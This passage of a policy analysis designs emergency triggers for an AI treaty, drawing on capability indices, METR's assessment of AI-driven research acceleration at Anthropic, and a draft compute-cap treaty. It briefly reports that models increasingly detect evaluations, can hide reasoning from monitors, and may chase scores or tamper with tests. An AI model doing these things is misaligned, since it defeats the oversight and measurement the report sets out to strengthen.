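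Fitting a line requires about five earlier records at minimum, which leaves eight models to forecast. Their departures from the forecasts, in points, are −0.5 (GPT-5), −2.3 (GPT-5 Pro), 0.0 (Gemini 3 Pro), +1.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro), 0.0 (GPT-5.3 Codex), +1.3 (GPT-5.4 Pro), +2.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) and +0.7 (Claude Fable 5). The typical error (root mean square) is 1.4 points.

The next step is to choose a threshold, and this requires some assumptions. The table below assumes that:

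- forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.4 points;
- seven models a year set a new record, which is close to the actual pace;
- a real jump adds either 3.5 or 7 points at once, equal to three or six months of progress;
- none of the eight models was a real jump, so every alarm among them was false.

| Threshold (points above forecast) | Alarms among the eight models | Expected false alarms per year | Chance of missing a three-month jump | Chance of missing a six-month jump |
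|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 4% | under 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 14% | under 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 36% | under 1% |
| 5 | 0 | under 0.01 | 86% | 8% |

A threshold of three points looks like a reasonable compromise. It would cause a false alarm about once in nine years and catch nearly every six-month jump, though it would miss more than a third of the smaller ones. The nine-year figure is probably optimistic, because eight forecasts are too few to estimate reliably how often large errors occur.

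Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, enough to fire a trigger set at either three or five points. Opus 4.7, at 1.0 points above, would have fired neither. If Anthropic's internal scores scatter about as much as the public ones, which nobody outside the company can check, Mythos Preview's departure from the trend was four times the typical error. But a trigger set at six months of extra progress, about seven points, would not have fired.

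The result also depends on whose trend the parties use. On the public index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 and was already behind the best models from other companies. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview was about eight points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's chart. If the same gap held on the public scale (another assumption), Mythos Preview would have scored about 163, roughly four points above the industry forecast of 158.8 for 7 April. That would fire a trigger with a threshold of three points but not one with a threshold of five. A company can make a large jump by its own standards by catching up with its competitors. The industry trend is therefore the better baseline for a treaty concerned with what AI can do anywhere, while a company's own trend is more useful for spotting a change in how that company does research.

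### Why a 24-hour time horizon could not have settled it

METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a treaty had set its threshold at, say, 24 hours, a government that wanted a pause could not have shown that the model had passed it, and the developer could not have shown that it hadn't. The same would be true of any threshold within that interval.

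That range covers 2.7 doublings. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months since 2024, so the range was equivalent to roughly eight months of progress. The jump the parties wanted to detect was equivalent to only about five months.

METR had the same trouble with Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its estimate of 12 hours came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was extremely noisy. The interval for Mythos Preview fits inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the intervals alone don't establish which model was better. A task-by-task comparison would reveal more.

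Converting one indicator into another does not solve this problem. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the rise in Anthropic's index to predict a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, well above the upper end of METR's interval.

Evaluators could instead measure how long a task a model can complete 80% of the time. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the best public models at a bit over an hour by that standard, so plenty of tasks are still too hard for them. But relatively niche tasks increasingly determine the score, and they may reveal little about whether a model can do AI research.

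### The record of November 2026

The top ECI score rose again in November 2026, from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, a five-point rise would take about four months, but this one came about two months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September. According to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, the record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023.

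The 13 records up to June give a forecast of 167.9 for 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The model scored 6.1 points above that forecast, which exceeds both the three-point and the five-point threshold and is slightly more than Mythos Preview's departure on Anthropic's index. Assuming a mid-September release, GPT-6 Astra was 3.2 points above the forecast, just enough to set off the three-point trigger. With a release on the last day of September, the departure would have been 2.7 points, and the trigger would not have fired.

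Refitting the trend line after each record makes later alarms less likely. Once GPT-6 Astra is included, the forecast for 9 November rises to 168.9 and the gap between it and Fable 5.2 shrinks to 5.1 points. After several fast releases, the faster pace would count as normal. The parties could prevent this by also keeping an older forecast without updating it, just as comparing new models with a fixed earlier one helps reveal a series of small improvements.

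Using Epoch AI's margin of error as the threshold would have led to an argument. Epoch AI publishes a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. The upper limit of that range was about 173.9 on 9 November and 174.1 three days later, so a score of 174 was above the range on the day of release but would have been inside it later that week.

A rate test would have given a clearer answer, but it would have been easy to game. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the record had risen 23.7 points in twelve months, from 150.3 on 9 November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 153.1 nine days after that date, so if Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 nine days later, the twelve-month rise would have been only 20.9 points. Under a limit of 22 points in twelve months, that delay would have been enough to avoid the trigger.

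### How the data themselves can change the answer

None of these results accounts for error in the scores themselves. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, and uncertainty grows with distance from that point. The rest probably comes from saturated benchmarks, on which the strongest models score close to the maximum. The error on a new record is now about three points in each direction, as large as the threshold in the worked example, and it will keep growing unless someone supplies harder benchmarks.

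Scores also change after publication, even when the models don't, because new results for some models and tests shift the estimates for others. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 speed-up used an earlier version of the index, which had Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead, at 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. Revisions of about a point could set off a two-point trigger, or cancel one, months later. The worked example doesn't account for such revisions, because it applies the September scores to the whole period. A treaty would need to specify which version of the index counts and whether a later revision can reopen a decision.

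Leaving out models that the public cannot use has the largest effect on the result. Epoch AI's table of public scores does not include Mythos Preview. The first Claude model to set a record after April was Fable 5 in June, which scored only 0.7 points above the forecast. By then, other companies' models had raised the trend. A commission relying on those scores would have seen no unusual jump that spring.

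Anthropic's index includes Mythos Preview, but outsiders cannot reproduce the index. According to the notes headed *Epoch AI*, Anthropic extended Epoch AI's method with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its data overlaps too little with public data for direct comparison. Anthropic could also have trained its models with those benchmarks in mind, which would inflate their scores. The writer Ramez Naam tried to convert the Mythos score to the public scale and found a smaller jump, but his conversion, made with Claude's help, may contain errors.

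Unreleased models also make April look more like the start of faster progress than a single step. From public models alone, a reader could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, after METR gained access to more of Anthropic's data, recent internal models no longer fit that account and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

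### A jump in one field: the UK's hardest cyber range

Scores on tests in a single field can change much more abruptly than a general index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, runs cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing attacks. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that Mythos Preview solved a range called The Last Ones in April 2026. That network contained a route planted for an attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range with no planted route.

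AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault.

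Twelve runs are few, but the result is much easier to interpret than METR's interval. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 let us be 95% confident that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are about eight points apart on the ECI, which is a little under seven months of progress. Between those two models, the success rate on the range went from 0% to 100%.

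Long tasks tend to behave this way. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs 20 steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole attack in about 1% of attempts, and one that does so 99% of the time completes it in about 82%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a jump in the completion rate.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test conditions, which limit what the result means. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials or hints, and had to recover the password hash, a scrambled but still usable form of the password, of an administrator account in the research part of the network. To do this, the models ran their own experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours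 and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

However, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated defences but no security team. It also had no cloud services or real users, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

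If a treaty had named Zero Energy as its indicator, the developer would certainly have pointed to the setup error, which meant the models did not pass the test AISI had intended. The result would still be hard to dismiss as a false alarm, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and AISI believes the two Astra models can do more than the test showed. A sensible clause would start a short, limited measure at once and require a corrected rerun within a few weeks. AISI already plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

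Recording the prediction beforehand was the most useful part of the trigger's design. AISI had said in advance what it expected in 2026, so nobody needs to fit a curve or choose a break point to see that the result was a surprise. But this only works if the prediction stays fixed. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that, according to AISI, cyber capabilities advanced faster than its forecasts throughout 2026, even though it kept revising them upward. Each revision would have made the next result look less surprising.

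The range's warning came late. AISI published its findings about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and by then GPT-6.2 Astra was already out. Once models solve a range every time, it can't detect another jump and testers have to build a new one. Zero Energy lasted for less time than AISI expected.

### What Kaplan proposes to measure

In a post of 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan discusses limits that companies would adopt voluntarily. His stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The choice of indicators is much the same for a treaty. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. This matters for an emergency trigger because developers can measure loss before they have a finished model to test.

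OpenAI's figures loosely fit the idea of an early warning. Zvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. That model's coding version was exactly on the ECI forecast in February 2026, and the next three OpenAI records were 1.3, 2.3 and about 3 points above their forecasts. Four models from one company are too few to establish that changes in pretraining loss come before changes in ECI.

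Loss may also fail to reflect a capability jump that comes from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but IT之家 reports that Kaplan puts them at 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index, a gap of more than a year of progress. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He notes that larger Claude models do better on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But he says models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes these scores harder to trust.

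Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss but raise a problem that would directly affect a trend trigger. While the limit holds, companies can keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the parties then relax the limit, or a company breaks it, a company could put all its stored improvements into one model and produce the kind of jump the agreement was meant to prevent. Parties that relax a limit should therefore expect the next model to depart from the trend, and should probably relax the limit in small steps.

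backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's training compute figure of 10^26 FLOP really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, because the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models and leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more. If Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 FLOP is right, a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would at least have caught Mythos Preview.

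In place of a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposes to combine several measures:

- benchmarks of finished models, such as the ECI;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research;
- outside auditors based inside the companies;
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

The benchmarks would have caught Mythos Preview only through Anthropic's internal scores, so the proposal depends heavily on the auditors. They could check a score before release and confirm which tests went into it. The auditors would also need access to models a company does not plan to release.

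Tests of evasion may become less reliable as models improve. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan still expects that more capable monitoring models could catch specific acts such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

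The speed of AI research is the most direct sign of recursive self-improvement on his list and the hardest for outsiders to observe. Anthropic had already tied a threshold in its safety policy to this speed.

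## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold and the METR assessment

Tests usually reveal a dangerous ability only when a model has it or is close to having it, but the pace of AI research may change earlier. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, capabilities improve faster and every other danger arrives sooner. If evaluators expect twelve months between the first sign of a weapons-related ability and the ability itself, doubling the pace would leave them six. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives a similar reason for watching AI research, which is that its acceleration could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

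AI progress could also accelerate well before AI can do research alone. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Governments would still need triggers for specific abilities, though, because they can't infer from a faster pace which danger is coming.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Either of two developments would meet its threshold for automated AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

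1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It must compare the new pace with the pace it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, in both cases without significant help from AI.
2. It is plausible that automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Growth in staff or compute doesn't count.

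Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' gain, or about 81 times (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive is not enough, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the definition in April to make this clear, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could refer to either inputs or results.

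The definition is easy to meet in two respects, because Anthropic need only expect a doubling and the link with automation need only be plausible. But Anthropic does not specify a measure of progress or a level of confidence. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that its models do not have dangerous goals, and that neither thieves nor its own staff could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The company can still pause, but Tom's Hardware reports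 that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

As an emergency trigger, the threshold mainly leads to more scrutiny. The firmest duty is outside review, which applies when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic must then show a nearly complete version to at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company, and it asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

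### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, and on 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis.

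According to Zvi's list from the report, METR's data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and staff surveys. METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff, which covered a broad range of topics but excluded especially sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

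The central calculation compared how fast Anthropic's internal capability index grew before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

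After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR had described a threefold pace of AI progress as unprecedented, and its range for one company now reaches that level. Team members disagreed considerably, although METR reports that most of the staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two. They had initially thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, since research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute.

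METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

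A treaty's wording determines whether an 80% contribution from AI would trigger its clause. On the benchmark figure, the pace rose by 90%. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would probably not have triggered a clause requiring AI alone to double the pace, but Anthropic's definition requires only that AI plausibly contributed a substantial part.

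The estimate of the acceleration could be too high, because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and because the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times understated AI's practical effects. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

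### Competing readings of the threshold

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the company below the threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's position was that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less sure of this than before because its task-based tests had begun to saturate.

The estimate in the private version was much closer to the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

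In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

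Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. She wrote that, based on her colleagues' assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Zvi, who quotes her, was surprised by how little acceleration METR's team had expected, but not by the result.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but promised that the company would report on this in the coming weeks and announce new safety and security steps. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling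 officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, so he interprets the policy on behalf of a company that was then preparing to go public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside review but does not make the decision.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how sure someone must be before calling the threshold crossed. Here are four possible rules, with the results they would give on METR's benchmark figures:

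| Rule | Would the trigger fire? |
|---|---|
| 95% interval lies wholly above 2 | No, it starts at 1.5 |
| Central estimate is at least 2 | No, it is 1.9 |
| A factor of 2 lies within the 95% interval | Yes, it runs from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Central estimate is at least 1.5 | Yes |

If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the pace had at least doubled was between a third and a half. The strictest rule would also trigger late, because with an interval of the same proportions, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the lower end passed 2. Anthropic's wording, with its "expect" and "plausible", is closest to the third rule, so Cotra's reading is reasonable. That reading still requires a judgment about the baseline, because METR compared the new pace with one particular period, while the policy uses the fastest extended pace without significant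 help from AI.

### Anthropic's own measures of automation

Anthropic had published several of its own figures before METR's assessment. The Anthropic article *When AI builds itself* covers how much code the company's engineers produce, and Tom's Hardware reports two of Anthropic's tests of Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that staff estimates of their own productivity come from informal polls and interviews that METR examined. Anthropic also tracks how much of its research work Claude leads.

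| Measure | Result | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the earlier level in the second quarter of 2026 | Coding has become much cheaper | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude needs less instruction | How much the work speeds up research |
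| Speeding up training code | From about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 | Rapid progress on one real research task | Skill at choosing what to study |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times with the best internal model | Staff find the models very useful | The pace of the whole company |
| Research work that Claude leads | 26% | A move from assisting to directing work | How important that work is |

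Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that it still implies a large one. In all his economic models, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and even a doubling of researchers' output would not by itself meet Anthropic's threshold.

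The polls are even weaker evidence. METR considered them very weak because staff answered with little effort, and because making individuals faster does not make a whole company faster to the same degree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier figure of fourfold productivity, which came only months before the 12-fold figure. Taken literally, the fourfold figure would mean that Anthropic valued AI help as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The writer, a sceptic, thought this very unlikely.

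The 26% is the most relevant of these measures to recursive self-improvement, but it depends on how Anthropic divides research into pieces and decides who leads each one. If people do the other 74% and would have done no more without Claude, total output is 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times what they would achieve alone, well short of METR's 1.9. The difference could come from Claude's help on work that people lead, which fits what staff told METR, or from causes other than AI. A treaty trigger based only on the share of work AI leads could therefore miss much of the acceleration.

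### The assessment as a model for a treaty

METR could do the assessment only because Anthropic agreed to it. A company that expected an unwelcome answer could have refused. The assessment also covers only one developer, so governments cannot use it to learn whether rivals had sped up by as much. If a treaty relied on voluntary access, the most open company might be the first to face a pause while a more secretive one carried on. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require every frontier developer to admit evaluators from the start.

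Publication is a harder problem. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

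McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold evidence from a treaty body, but the second reason is serious, because publishing everything could spread the methods an agreement was meant to slow down. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions and backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might satisfy American legislators, but a foreign government would still have to trust a Californian nonprofit's conclusion without seeing the evidence. Parties to a treaty would probably need inspectors they chose themselves, who could read the full report in confidence.

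Full access would not end the argument either, because much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. A treaty therefore needs a rule for ambiguous results. One option is to reverse the vote, as the Iran snapback does, so that a finding that the pace had plausibly doubled would start a short, limited measure unless the parties voted to stop it.

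The assessment was also slow compared with the progress it measured, and a one-off study cannot keep up with such progress for long. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold by 15 July, and the public learned this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. At twice the old pace, sixteen weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. The Indian Express lists three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October.

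### Embedded evaluators and what they may publish

Embedded evaluators are meant to shorten that delay by staying inside a company. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and can publish less freely. McCandlish described the embedded arrangement as separate from the acceleration assessment, for which Anthropic's redaction rights were much broader.

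OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle apply the same test of acceleration to each. It may not be able to publish the comparison, since either company might treat its own results as confidential. The agreed scopes could also limit the comparison, because an evaluator that OpenAI has admitted to study one kind of risk may have no access to the data that would reveal another.

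Both arrangements also depend on the companies' continued cooperation. A treaty could make access compulsory and set the redaction rules, but it would need to treat the right to request a delay with particular care. A delay of even a few weeks could hold back the main conclusion, which is the only part of the report that a trigger needs and which might survive redaction. To avoid this, the treaty could let evaluators immediately send its monitoring body a short confidential notice of the estimated pace and its uncertainty, while they and the company settle what to publish.

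## A draft treaty that caps training compute, and how the cap would be lifted

A cap on training compute avoids much of the dispute that METR and Anthropic had over evidence, because nobody has to measure what a model can do. The parties count the operations used in training and forbid any run above a fixed number. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. The treaty would halt AI development well short of superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have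 to last decades, and accept that neither government is ready to agree to it.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), suggested banning systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulating those above 10^21 FLOP and reviewing both limits at least once a year. It was much shorter than the MIRI draft and left the design of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. The MIRI draft keeps the figure of 10^24 but adds an agency, inspections and rules on chips and research.

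### Why the draft counts compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also want to prevent dangerous models from being created, because once one exists, governments must control every use of it too. Training compute can be calculated in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the run.

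The draft supports its cap on training compute with a second limit, on hardware. Any set of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips must sit in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. Anyone may keep a smaller set, on the theory that two years is too long for a secret training run to be practical.

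| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

The draft treaty, which appeared in November 2025, set the cap deliberately low. It would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Companies could keep running existing models.

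A developer in the middle band must show inspectors its code and data, and may use only training methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, can ask for copies of the model during training. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. This is the closest the draft comes to an emergency trigger based on capability. The draft specifies who decides and what they can order, but it sets no threshold, no standard of evidence, and no condition for lifting the pause beyond the agency's own judgment.

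### Who can change the limits

An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and it acts only when they agree. The technical body proposes changes to the limits, and either member can veto any change.

In an emergency, where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The agency can therefore act within hours, but a single government can end the measure after a month by withholding its consent. It might be able to end the measure sooner, because each member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions and it is unclear from the draft whether that veto applies during the thirty days.

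The MIRI draft could copy the Iran snapback by keeping an emergency change in force until both members vote to end it. This would give a great deal of power to the Director-General, whom the Council can dismiss. An appeal to outside experts within the thirty days would give some protection against a false alarm.

### Inspections and protective actions

Any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects a violation. Once the Council agrees, the host country must give access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

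The need for consensus weakens inspections considerably, because the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the inspected state cannot refuse (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). But no party to that convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the stronger version has no record of success either. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's own intelligence services. The technical body must share everything it learns with both countries, and neither may interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

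A party can also demand an explanation from another party, which must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, call for sanctions, or demand that the violator give up AI hardware.

The draft treaty also allows "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to, any party may take necessary and proportionate steps to prevent it, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Force is meant to be a last resort, after sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a party can skip those stages in an emergency. A party that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Protective actions can also be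 taken against countries that never joined the treaty or have left it.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way in any case, and that writing it down strengthens deterrence and allows the treaty to set limits. The argument has some merit, but the clause gives the treaty's most drastic measure one of its loosest triggers. The attacking state decides for itself whether the evidence is credible. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore meet the definition, although models that people could freely download in 2025 were trained with more compute. The proportionality requirement ought to rule out a missile strike in such a case, but the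 attacker also judges what is proportionate.

### What the cap is worth after two years

A fixed cap permits stronger models every year because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, as Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models illustrate. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP does what once took C × g^t, and a cap of C must fall to C / g^t to keep the same effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose method underlies the ECI, estimates g at about six. After two years the factor is 6 × 6 = 36. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP then does what once took 3.6 × 10^25, and a cap of 10^24 must fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 to keep the same effect.

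Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of a factor of two to six per year, and the MIRI draft assumes a factor of three. The table applies each rate to the draft's limits.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run is worth after two years | Cap of constant effect after two years | Time sixteen H100s need to reach that cap | Time until an unreported 10^22 run matches the original ban |
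|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 183 days | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days | 2.6 years |

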